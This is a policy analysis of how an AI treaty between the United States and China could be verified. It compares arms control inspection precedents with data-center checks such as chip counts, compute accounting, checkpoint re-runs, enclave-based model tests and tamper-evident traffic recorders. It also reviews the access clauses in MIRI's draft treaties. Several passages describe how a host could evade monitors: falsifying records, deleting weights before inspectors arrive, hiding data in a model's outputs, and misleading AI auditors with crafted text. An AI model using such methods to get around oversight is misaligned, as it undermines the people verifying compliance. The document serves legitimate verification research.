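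Chennery and colleagues find that international bodies tend to have wider access to areas, while states inspecting each other tend to get a closer look at particular items. The INF Treaty fits this pattern, since it limited inspectors to a fixed list of sites but let them measure individual missiles. The database also contains ten promises not to interfere with the other side's satellites and other national technical means, and seven bans on concealment, all 17 of them in two-party treaties.

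*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), by a third team at the event, scored the verification terms of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. START I scored highest (58.69), followed by New START (56.84), the INF Treaty (53.74) and the 2015 Iran deal (48.82). The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no agreed inspection system, scored 18.82.

The score combines six variables:

| Variable | Weight |
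|---|---|
| Number of verification mechanisms | 2.0 |
| Depth of access | 2.0 |
| Whether inspections start automatically | 1.5 |
| How many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover | 1.5 |
| Independence of the inspectors | Lower |
| Provisions on national technical means | Lower |

Wan and colleagues chose these weights because they think the top four variables bear most directly on verification, but users can change the weights in their online tool. For example, one treaty might rate 0.8 out of 1 for depth of access and 0.2 for independence, and another might have those ratings reversed. If depth counts twice as much as independence, the first treaty scores 0.6 and the second 0.4. With equal weights, both score 0.5. Someone who cares most about whether third countries will believe the inspectors could reasonably give independence more weight and rank the second treaty first.

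The score also measures what governments agreed to in writing, whether or not they carried it out. New START ranks second although no inspections took place under it in its last five years.

Wan and colleagues attribute the highest scores to "political symmetry", meaning that both sides had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks. This explains the American–Soviet treaties well but not the Iran deal, because Iran received sanctions relief in exchange for access, not the right to inspect the other members.

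### What carries over to Washington and Beijing

Reciprocity is probably the feature that would carry over best to an AI agreement. The United States and China each have AI projects that the other would like to see, and each could answer an abusive request with one of its own. Their programmes would not need to be the same size. The Soviet Union opened four times as many sites as the United States and destroyed 1,846 missiles, compared with 846 for the Americans. Equal yearly quotas helped by giving each side the same number of visits, however many sites the other had listed.

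Inspectors could also count AI chips, but they could not tell what a chip is computing by measuring it, the way they could identify a missile. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the same chips can train medical models and cyberweapons. A rule that only capped the number of chips could borrow a lot from the INF Treaty. If the rule also depended on what the chips were doing, inspectors would need to look closer than they ever did at Votkinsk, where they did not see the secrets inside the plant.

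Another difference is who owns the sites. The missile treaties mostly covered military bases and weapons plants, whose owners were part of the government or depended on its contracts. Most large AI data centers belong to companies, and many serve outside customers who have their own secrets. The United States accepted Soviet inspectors at a private plant in Magna, but it gave up inspections of suspect sites partly to keep them off private property.

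Baker is more optimistic. He argues that nuclear inspectors have already dealt with company secrets and with materials with both civilian and military uses, and that states accepted the burden. He thinks the problems of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse, given enough preparation, above all inspection methods that protect the data on the chips. But his precedents come from different systems. International inspectors handled most of the civilian sites, while the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missiles. The OPCW's routine inspection of chemical plants, which both the United States and China accept, comes closest to combining the two, but its inspectors work for an international body, not a rival.

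Baker also observes that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one. Shortly before the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union had tried out inspections under the Stockholm Document of 1986, which they signed with 33 other states. It let teams of four officers observe large military exercises on request, and the host could not refuse. Harahan counts five such inspections in 1987, only one of them by the United States. The United States and China have not inspected each other under any agreement of their own, even one this modest.

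## Inspecting a data center and a training run

Inspectors could count the chips in a data center on their first day. Finding out what those chips have been calculating is much harder, and methods that reveal more about it also expose more of the host's secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

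The host has four main kinds of secret to protect. The model's weights are probably the most valuable. Training methods, such as the code and the choice of data, would help a rival build its own model, and an inspector could remember a method without copying anything. The third is customers' data, including whatever people and companies have typed into the model. The fourth is any military or intelligence work that some of the chips may be doing and that the host does not want to acknowledge.

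| What inspectors do | Rule it helps to check | Secrets most at risk | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count chips and check serial numbers | A cap on chips, or a duty to declare them | The scale of military computing | Possible now, if the host gives access |
| Examine network links | A limit on joining chips together for training | The design of the cluster | Visual checks possible now; automatic recorders in development |
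| Read power and usage records | A limit on compute, or a ban on undeclared runs | When customers and the military are active, and how much they use | Meters exist; reliable ways to interpret them do not |
| Re-run samples of a declared computation | The truth of a declaration about a training run | Training methods, data and weights | Needs a facility that both sides trust |
| Test a model | A duty to pass safety tests | Weights, and what the model can do | Small pilots |

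### Counting chips and following cables

Inspectors would compare serial numbers with the host's list, install cameras and check the building for hidden rooms, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments could begin this immediately if they agreed to let inspectors in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates on-site inspection as deployable now, but adds that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Remote video inspections could reduce the labour, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes them as fairly well established and intrusive only during setup.

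A count of the chips is enough to enforce a cap on them and to work out the most the site can compute, but inspectors cannot use it to determine what the chips are for.

Inspectors could learn a little more from the cables. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer questions (called inference) send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference to enforce a limit on training. The host would divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links out of it. The slow links could carry answers to customers but not the updates that chips share during training. Inspectors could check the links without seeing any code, although they would learn how the host had arranged its cluster. The rule is crude because it would also block large training runs on those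 chips that the agreement allowed.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

To check a limit on compute, inspectors could keep a balance like the one UNSCOM drew up for Iraqi weapons:

unexplained chip-hours = chip-hours available − chip-hours explained by verified records

The chip count gives the first number on the right, and the host's register of completed work gives the second. The host passes if the unexplained hours are too few for a violation.

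Power meters could help to expose a false register. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three warning signs: the declared work took longer than it should have, the chips drew more power than the work required, or the detailed pattern of the readings did not fit the work. These measurements are taken from outside the chip, so they leave a margin of error.

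At a large site, even a small unexplained margin is a lot of computing. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second and running at 40% of that speed on average. Together they do 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second, or about 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days. If inspectors could explain 95% of this, the other 5% would still come to 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Baker and colleagues accept this weakness. They think such measurements suit an agreement that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing, but warn that this share will become more dangerous as developers learn to do more with less compute.

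Inspectors might also try to tell from the readings whether chips are training a model or running one. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone would be enough if a government was trying to mislead inspectors. They think it would be easier if the host briefly showed its code to inspectors, who could then learn what each kind of work looks like on those machines. AI can do some of this analysis. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, June 2026) describes a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which Anthropic's model Claude used readings such as power, memory use and temperature to estimate whether chips were training and how large the model was. Nobody yet knows how well this would work if the host was trying to fool it.

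Power and usage records contain no model weights or customer messages, so a host might be fairly willing to share them. But they could show a sudden rise in a military customer's activity, for example just before an operation.

### Re-running part of the work

Re-running a sample of the work is a much stronger check on a training declaration. During training, a developer saves copies of the unfinished weights, called checkpoints. Inspectors could pick two consecutive checkpoints at random, run the declared code on the declared data from the earlier one, and see whether the result matches the later one.

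A match is good evidence but not quite proof. Baker and colleagues point out that, for proof, it must also be practically impossible to produce a matching record without doing the declared work. Researchers have proposed extra tests to catch forged records, but it is unclear which combination of tests would catch them all.

An honest host could also fail the test, because a second run may differ slightly from the first. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. Cankaya argues that inspectors could reproduce the original result exactly if the host recorded details such as its software versions and how many requests the chips processed together.

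Inspectors would not have to repeat much of the work. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* of them at random, they will find at least one false record with probability

P = 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of catching a host that falsified 0.1% of its records. The number of checks does not depend on how many records there are, so the method takes little effort at large sites.

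Checking a sample of records works much better for enforcing rules about large training runs than for enforcing bans on particular uses of a model. Suppose the host of the 100,000-chip site used 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP over 100 days for a secret training run and recorded it as ordinary work. The run would take up 2.9% of the site's computing in that period, and 100 checks would find part of it about 95% of the time, provided that each check covered an equal amount of computing and always recognised a false record. If one record in a million showed a banned use, 3,200 checks would find one only 0.3% of the time.

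Re-running exposes nearly everything the host wants to keep secret, because whoever does it needs the code, the data and the weights. That may be why fewer proposals include it than include on-site inspectors. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for controlling AI development and found on-site inspectors in seven but re-running in only three.

### Testing a model

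An agreement might require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. A host could present a harmless model for testing and release another, so inspectors would need to compare the weights and code they tested with those in use.

Here the inspectors also have secrets to protect, such as their test questions. If the developer sees the questions, it can train the model to answer them well, and the test becomes worthless.

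Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, report a pilot that protected both sides. Google supplied a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and outside evaluators supplied private questions, some of them from Singapore's AI safety institute. The test took place in a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. It worked as follows:

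1. Each side checked a signed fingerprint of the software in the enclave to confirm that it was the software they had agreed on.
2. Google sent in the weights and the evaluators sent in the questions, both encrypted.
3. The enclave ran only code that both sides had approved.
4. The evaluators received overall scores, and the enclave shut down.

The encryption adds less than 5% to the computing cost. A similar 2024 trial by the UK's AI safety institute and Anthropic used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of test data. The 2026 pilot was more realistic because both organisations had something to lose.

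The pilot still required trust in the companies that made and ran the hardware. Trask and colleagues say that the owner of the computers and the chip maker could break the protection by working together. Google owned both the computers and the model, so the evaluators had to trust it not to collude with a chip maker.

That may be acceptable between a company and its evaluators, but China would have little reason to trust American chips to protect its secrets from the United States or to report accurately on an American model. Such chips may also be insecure. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who broke an Intel security component with a laptop in 2020. Flaws built into a chip are usually permanent, and by their estimate, replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips would cost $120 billion.

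### What happens while inspectors wait

The access rights that states have accepted for chemical and nuclear sites allow very different delays before inspectors enter. The table applies four of these rights to the same site with 100,000 chips, assuming that a forbidden run continues until inspectors enter. The last column compares the computation done by then with the run of 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP described at the start.

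| Delay before entry | Where it comes from | What the site computes in that time | Share of the example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | Nuclear inspectors already on a site | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 0.3% |
| 24 hours | Ordinary complementary access | 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 4% |
| 120 hours | Chemical weapons challenge inspection | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 20% |
| 24 days | The 2015 Iran deal | 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 96% |

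Under the Iran timetable, the host could nearly finish the run before inspectors entered. Even the chemical weapons timetable would let it complete a fifth of the run. An agreement meant to stop a run, and not just discover it afterwards, would need entry within hours or a way to switch the chips off until inspectors arrive.

Faster entry does much less to preserve evidence. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16,000 gigabits. A link at the edge of a data center, which typically carries 100 gigabits per second, could move one copy in 160 seconds and 45 copies in two hours. The host could then delete the original and the training logs.

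The building and the chips would still be there after 24 days, but evidence of the training run might be gone. Inspectors in Iran found uranium particles at sites that had been in use about 17 years earlier. Inspectors at a data center could not count on finding similar traces after a careful deletion.

### Why chemical-style managed access fits badly

If an AI agreement copied the chemical weapons rule that lets a host cover its computers or log them off, inspectors could count the covered machines and read the electricity meter, but they could not check what the machines had been computing. Switching the machines off would also erase their working memory.

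The host would still have to make "every reasonable effort" to settle the inspectors' concern by other means. But most other means would also depend on those computers, or on records the host had written.

In a data center the host often cannot separate its secrets from the evidence. A model's weights, for example, are secret but are also the best evidence of what the host trained. An AI agreement would therefore have to let inspectors check secret files without letting them take the contents away.

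Some features of managed access would carry over. Inspectors could still work with escorts, and the host could keep them out of rooms unrelated to AI. The British method of random selection would also work well if inspectors chose among records as well as buildings.

### Records the host cannot secretly change

If evidence can disappear in minutes, the host has to commit itself to a record before anyone suspects a violation. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device for this that would sit on the cables between a data center and the outside world. It relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. Anyone can compute a file's hash, but the file can't be reconstructed from it. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different hash.

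1. The device reads all the data that enters or leaves and computes hashes of it.
2. It sends only the hashes to the inspectors. A glass splitter in the cable gives the host an identical copy, so the host can confirm that nothing else is going out.
3. The host stores the data itself.
4. Later, the inspectors choose hashes at random, and the host must produce the matching data for checking in a guarded facility.

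If the host has altered the data, the hashes will not match. If it has deleted the data, it cannot answer the challenge, which Cankaya would treat as a failed test. Missing records in Iraq left inspectors unable to reach a conclusion, but under an AI agreement, losing the records could itself be a violation.

The storage looks affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 100,000 chips would need to store at most 1,260 petabytes (1.26 billion gigabytes) a year if the chips were used only to serve customers and ran at full speed. Hard drives for that much data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data center. The researchers deliberately assumed very wasteful storage, so the real figure could be far lower.

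An inspector could work out a very short message from its hash by hashing all likely messages and looking for a match. Cankaya and colleagues would prevent this by having each hash cover a longer stretch of text.

The device would make it harder to get the results of a secret computation out, but would not directly stop the computation. A host could still hide data in the small random variations of its model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that at most about 0.1 bits per word or word fragment could escape this way once inspectors re-run samples of the answers. At that rate, a host that controlled every answer from 100,000 chips at full speed would need about nine days to smuggle out a 2-terabyte model, compared with under three minutes over an unwatched link. That is much slower, but it would not contain a model for good. The chips could also send data by radio or through the power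 lines, so someone would have to guard the whole building against both.

When Cankaya and colleagues presented the design in 2026, nobody had tested the complete device. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Similar equipment already records traffic on stock exchanges and military networks.

Training is harder to record than inference, because most of its traffic stays inside the building. Inspectors would have to place recorders between servers or chips, where each recorder could fill a 1-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, according to Baker and colleagues, so it could keep only a random sample. A reply in an online discussion, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until inspectors can verify training. This is practical, but the audits could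 discover a forbidden model only after the host had made it.

Companies may install some of the necessary equipment for their own protection. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) recommends dividing up data centers and using one-way data links to keep foreign governments from stealing models, and says companies could build such sites with proven technology. A site with few, tightly controlled connections would also be easier for inspectors to watch. But inspectors cannot check encrypted traffic unless the host later supplies the keys.

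### Answers without the data behind them

Someone still has to look at the data that the host produces. An article in Lawfare describes how two rivals might do this, with one side running agreed code on its private data and the other seeing only the result but able to confirm that the right code and data were used.

Baker and colleagues would do it in a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both sides guard. The inspectors would supply and secure the computers so that they could trust the results. The host would control the room, supervise who went in and out, and limit how much information could leave.

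Cankaya's version needs even less trust. It would sit inside the host's data center and might take up only three racks. The host, the inspectors and a third party would each supply a computer built from different parts. The three computers would receive the same data, repeat the declared computation and compare their answers. Nothing would leave the room unless the answers matched, and even then the inspectors might learn only that the records they had challenged had passed the check.

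One precedent from nuclear arms control is CIVET, a system built to analyse radiation readings from warheads without revealing their design. It keeps the measurements secret and shows inspectors only whether the object passed.

Inspectors could not steal the model through such short answers. A thousand yes-or-no answers contain at most 1,000 bits, while the 2-terabyte model contains 16 trillion. But if inspectors could ask anything, a single answer could reveal a valuable secret, such as whether the host had trained the model on submarine data. The host would therefore want to approve the questions in advance.

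A host that knows the exact test can prepare for it. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details and keeping others secret. For example, the two sides could agree on the rule and the form of the answer, while the inspectors keep the test questions private. The host could also limit the inspectors' program, such as by allowing it to query the model but not read individual weights.

Some rules fit a yes-or-no answer better than others. A computer can easily tell whether a model is on an approved list. Deciding whether a conversation about chemistry amounted to help with a weapon takes judgement, and human inspectors would have to read the conversation. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might do this instead, since the two sides could erase an auditor's memory afterwards. But a host could try to trick an AI auditor with misleading text.

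A check could fail even if the host had not cheated, because a cosmic ray can flip a bit and software has bugs. The agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every error as a violation, but excusing them all would let the host pass off cheating as a malfunction. Cankaya cites the mistaken belief that Iraq had banned weapons as a warning against acting on ambiguous evidence. He wants the two sides to agree beforehand on how the host would reveal more, step by step, until they found the cause.

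Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the guarded room. They let the host prove that a computation gave the stated result without showing anyone the data. They are still slow to produce. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass of 2,048 words or word fragments through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, a thousand random checks would take the chip about nine days. That is tolerable, but the leading models are much larger, so their proofs would take longer. The proofs also use whole numbers, so they do not yet exactly reproduce the rounding of AI chips.

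### How soon inspectors could use these methods

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods they had studied needed years of research before they could be used. In 2025 Harack and colleagues thought governments could not yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues gave no single date, but they expected that hosts could get around the technical methods until researchers had made substantial progress.

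Cankaya aims to install the system within weeks or months, using parts already on sale. The longer estimates may be closer to his than they look, because they include research, while his covers installation. Showing that a hostile government could not defeat the recorders and computers would take longer than buying them, and few people were working on that in 2026. According to Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, about 40 people attended a workshop in Berkeley on verifying AI treaties. They mostly agreed on a first version of the system, which would combine added recording devices with a closed facility for checking the results. They found almost no one in China working on the subject.

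Methods that rely on people are available now. Baker and colleagues recommend confidential interviews and programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers. Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. But most of the Iraqi scientists whom UNMOVIC asked for private interviews never agreed to one, and an engineer with a family in an authoritarian country might be just as reluctant. AI is also taking over more of the engineering, so a secret project may need fewer people in future.

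Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort at a known site, because the operator can cut the power to every chip from a single point. Inspectors can then check that the chips are off. A shutdown is very expensive for the host, which gives it a reason to accept more intrusive checks instead.

None of this helps at a site the inspectors do not know about. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centers using more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A hidden site with 10,000 of the chips in the example would complete 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 29 days. The research group Epoch AI has matched only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to particular buildings, although it was looking only for large ones.

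New chips could be easier to track than those sold before the agreement. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the memory and machinery they require, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site. To find the older chips, inspectors would need sales records, intelligence and informants, and then a right to enter the suspected buildings.

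## Access clauses in proposed AI agreements and laws

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a proposed AI treaty, would let inspectors into a suspected building within 24 hours. It appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone. Its drafters warn that they are not policymakers or experts in international law, and that many of their numbers are guesses.

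The draft would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times that much computation, according to *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Members would report runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in advance to a new International Superintelligence Agency. They would also have to move any set of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 for all 16 in 2025) into declared facilities that the agency monitors continuously. Smaller sets are less of a worry because 16 H100s running at 40% of full speed would need about five years to reach the banned level.

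### Article X and the chemical convention

Continuous monitoring covers only the facilities that members declare. Article X of the If Anyone Builds It draft provides for challenge inspections of suspected sites. Any member may request an inspection, and the agency's own analysis can also prompt one, but a majority of the agency's 15-member executive council must approve it. The five permanent members of the Security Council would sit on the executive council without a veto, and other members would elect the remaining ten.

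The AI council must vote to approve an inspection, so the request would fail if eight of the 15 members voted no, abstained or stayed away. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours. The draft sets no deadline for the AI council's decision and does not bar the accused state from voting. A permanent member suspected of a secret run could therefore block an inspection if seven other members also withheld their approval.

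After the vote, the draft requires the host to open the site within 24 hours. This is much stricter than the chemical convention, which allows the host up to 120 hours from the shortest permitted notice.

Even 24 hours may be too slow, because the draft's limit on training is so low. A hidden site with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and running at 40% of that speed, would reach the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in just under three days. If the accuser first used the draft's dispute procedure, the accused would have five days to explain itself before the council considered an inspection. The site could complete two forbidden runs before inspectors entered.

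While the inspectors wait, the draft lets officials watch the site and inspect any people or vehicles leaving it. Chemical weapons inspectors cannot search people or their private cars, so the draft closes a gap that would let someone carry out a model on a small drive. But it does not mention data cables, and a fast link could send out a large model in under three minutes. The officials may also come from any member state, including the accuser, which could easily start a second dispute if, for example, an American official searched a Chinese engineer at the gate.

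Both the accuser and the host must approve the inspectors. The agency would keep lists of approved inspectors, which should prevent some last-minute arguments. But the draft sets no deadline for objections, so a host could reject inspectors after learning of the request, which the test-ban treaty forbids. This is a realistic worry, since Iran objected to 38 IAEA inspectors less than a month after the first UN sanctions against it.

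Under the draft, the agency could carry out at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one member's territory, unless the council changed the limit, and each inspection would need a separate majority vote. The INF Treaty also began with 20 short-notice inspections a year, but neither superpower needed anyone's approval to use them.

Article X gives the host no right to managed access, such as covering a screen or closing a room, though inspectors must take "absolute care" with sensitive information and report only what bears on the treaty. Inspectors seem to get anytime-anywhere access once the 24 hours are up, but the article does not list what they may do inside, such as copy logs or test a model. The chemical convention's negotiators spent years on such details because a host can use any gap in the rules to delay. The draft leaves most details to unwritten annexes.

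### Inspections backed by the threat of force

If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, order a member to give up chips or call for sanctions. It can also recommend "Protective Actions", which range from sabotaging computers to destroying them in a military strike. Members may take such actions without waiting for the council if they have credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. Under the draft, force is a last resort, and the council reviews each use afterwards.

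These measures apply to states that never joined the treaty as well as to members. The draft therefore combines negotiated access with a threat against outsiders, and does not require a Security Council vote. Its legal basis is the right of self-defence against an armed attack in Article 51 of the UN Charter. This basis is weak because many governments would deny that a training run is an armed attack.

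The threat of attack may encourage some governments to join and obey, but it also gives them a reason to hide things. Within 120 days, each member would have to tell the agency the location of every covered cluster and the type and number of its chips, and this register would be just as useful for planning a strike. Iran has already used the danger of attack to justify keeping inspectors away from its enriched uranium.

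A state would have to give 12 months' notice to leave the treaty, twice what the test-ban treaty requires. During that time it would have to hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. A government that had decided to leave might well ignore this requirement, and then the other members would have to choose between letting it leave and using force.

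### A version for the United States and China

In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance team published a similar draft for the United States and China, which other countries could join later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) keeps the 24-hour rule, the searches at the exits and the limit of 20 inspections a year. But challenge inspections need consensus on an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either country could stop an inspection of its own sites. MIRI's team says it modelled the clause on the chemical convention, but it left out the rule that makes the convention's clause strong, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to block it.

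The version for two countries depends far more on permanent monitoring. Members must accept continuous checks at every declared facility, including inspectors, cameras and re-runs of declared work. If the agreement's technical body decides that these methods cannot rule out forbidden training, the host must switch the chips off, and inspectors must confirm that they stay off.

According to MIRI, American and Chinese inspectors on site would also have to approve any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Delay would hurt the host, because it could not begin the run until it had satisfied the inspectors, whereas in a challenge inspection a host with something to hide benefits from delay. But either country could abuse this power by holding up a harmless medical model to help its own companies. To guard against this, the book's draft treats a run as approved if the agency does not respond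 within 30 days, although the agency can extend its review as often as it likes.

For military sites, the drafters suggest using more automated checks and giving foreign inspectors less physical access to the most sensitive facilities. They acknowledge that armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, and that other members may see separate rules for these sites as unfair. A more serious problem is that a government planning a secret run would probably choose one of these facilities.

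Both drafts would also restrict AI research, which is hard to check by looking at machines, so inspectors would interview researchers. The US–China version adds that the researcher's own government may oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. Most of the Iraqi scientists UN inspectors approached avoided even private interviews, and a Chinese or American researcher with an official in the room would probably say little. The drafts also offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and travel documents, which might help more than interviews if governments agreed to let their own engineers leave.

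The drafters want to restrict research mainly because the computation needed to train a model of a given ability is falling, by a factor of three each year according to an estimate they cite. On that trend, the limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years to give the same assurance. Inspectors would soon need access to small offices and perhaps to homes, which the drafters oppose.

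*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concluded in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to halt AI development. MIRI's later summary proposes starting with smaller steps. The two countries would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then begin notifying each other of major training runs, and then test verification methods together before accepting binding limits.

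### Inspections without an accuser

Under the drafts based on the chemical convention, either a government must make a public accusation or the agency's analysts must find a reason for an inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues instead propose an AI treaty organisation that would run a global monitoring network, collecting power-grid data, chip export records, cloud-computing usage patterns, and readings that companies shared voluntarily. Inspectors would visit the largest facilities routinely and go elsewhere when the data looked unusual or a member asked them to.

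Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity should automatically trigger a challenge inspection. They argue that states do not request these inspections when a great power protects the suspect, so the system should not depend on anyone's willingness to accuse. Such protection is only part of the reason states have never used the challenge procedure for chemical weapons. An automatic trigger would help with the other reasons too, because no government would have to reveal its intelligence or be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing.

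The alarm threshold is hard to set. If the network checked 1,000 sites every day and wrongly flagged an innocent site 0.1% of the time, it would produce 365 false alarms a year. To keep false alarms down to 20 a year worldwide, it could wrongly flag a site only once in about 18,000 checks. A less sensitive alarm would miss more real violations, and every government would know roughly how unusual its activity could be before inspectors came. Staff could screen out many false alarms by first asking the host for an explanation, but they would then be making the accusation that the trigger was meant to avoid.

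An automatic trigger also cannot make the host admit inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave open how quickly the host must admit them and what happens if it refuses. They say more work is needed on how to set the triggers and put the access rules into practice.

Their historical data supports the emphasis on monitoring. International inspectorates have used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. The difference may partly reflect what each kind of treaty covers, since cameras suit a nuclear plant better than a missile base.

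An AI inspection agency would be harder to staff than existing inspectorates, because the companies it inspects could pay the same people several times as much. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The agency's procedures would also become outdated quickly, because AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months.

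### Declared runs and a joint secretariat

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a less demanding agreement, under which the United States and China would declare to each other any training run above a set size before it began. They could train models as large as they liked, provided they declared and monitored the runs.

National law in each country would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A secretariat run jointly by the two governments would compare these records with lists of chips and data from other monitoring. If the evidence suggested a violation, the secretariat could ask for managed access. The governments would agree beforehand what counted as a serious breach and what the penalties would be, which might include extra inspections or the loss of access to the other country's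 market.

The secretariat would make the request, so neither government would have to accuse the other publicly. But the two governments would share control of the secretariat, and Daley does not say how it would decide whether to request access if their officials disagreed. If both sides had to agree, the secretariat would have the same weakness as MIRI's council.

| Question | If Anyone Builds It | MIRI's US–China version | Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Daley |
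|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may trigger it? | Any member, or the council | Any member, or the council | An automatic alarm, a member's request or a routine schedule | The joint secretariat |
| Who may stop it? | Eight of 15 council members, by withholding a yes vote | The United States or China | Not specified | Not specified |
| How much notice does the host get? | 24 hours from the council's decision | 24 hours from the council's decision | Not specified | Not specified, but the process should be rapid |
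| Which places does it cover? | Any suspected site in a member state | Any suspected site in a member state | Sites with unusual activity and the largest facilities | Sites connected with a suspected breach |
| What may inspectors do inside? | Not listed for challenge inspections | Not listed for challenge inspections | Not specified | Whatever the two sides settle under managed access |
| What may the host shield? | Nothing, but inspectors must protect its secrets | Nothing in a challenge inspection; sensitive declared sites may get less physical access | Not specified | Information that the check does not need |
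| What follows a refusal? | Possible sanctions, loss of chips or, at worst, force | The same, but council penalties need both countries' consent | Not specified | Penalties agreed in advance |

Daley's agreement would appeal to both governments only if each expected the other to keep developing AI and neither thought that a small lead would give it lasting dominance. If the leading country believed that a few months' advantage would decide the competition, it would be giving up that advantage by warning its rival. Daley accepts this and says that verification cannot create a shared interest where none exists.

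### When better monitoring is also better spying

Daley's main argument is that better monitoring technology can make an agreement harder to reach. He begins with the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who explain why arms control is rare. A state needs to see enough to know that its rival is complying, but what it sees may also help it in a later war. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that some technologies make this problem worse than others. A missile silo is easy to recognise and stands apart from civilian life, while a fermentation tank in an ordinary factory can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large AI data center is as visible as a missile silo, but it can mix civilian and military work, as the factory can.

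AI software that helps inspectors spot a forbidden run in power and usage records can also reveal how often a company starts experiments, how reliable a country's computers are and how fast it could mobilise them in a crisis. It can combine the records with satellite pictures, job advertisements and scientific papers. The host also has to consider what better software might extract from stored records years later.

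The host fears spying and restricts the records. The other side becomes less sure that the host is complying, and opponents of the agreement at home use the doubt to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks would expose more secrets, so the host becomes more afraid of spying and the cycle repeats.

A made-up example shows how a better monitoring tool can prevent a deal. Suppose access is scored from 0 to 10. The monitoring state needs at least 4 to be confident and the host will grant at most 5, so they can agree on anything from 4 to 5. New software lets the monitoring state be equally confident with 3. But the host knows the software can also find more of its secrets, so it lowers its limit to 2, and no deal is possible. If the host had lowered its limit only to 4.5, the range for agreement would have grown. Daley does not measure whether better tools reduce the access a monitoring state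 needs by more than they reduce the access a host will grant, so his argument shows that better monitoring can backfire, but not how often.

Engineers reply that a check need not reveal the underlying data. For example, the analysis could take place in a facility that both sides guard. Harack and colleagues deliberately based their five-year forecast for such checks on unfavourable assumptions. They assumed that developers can split training across many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and spies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even that work.

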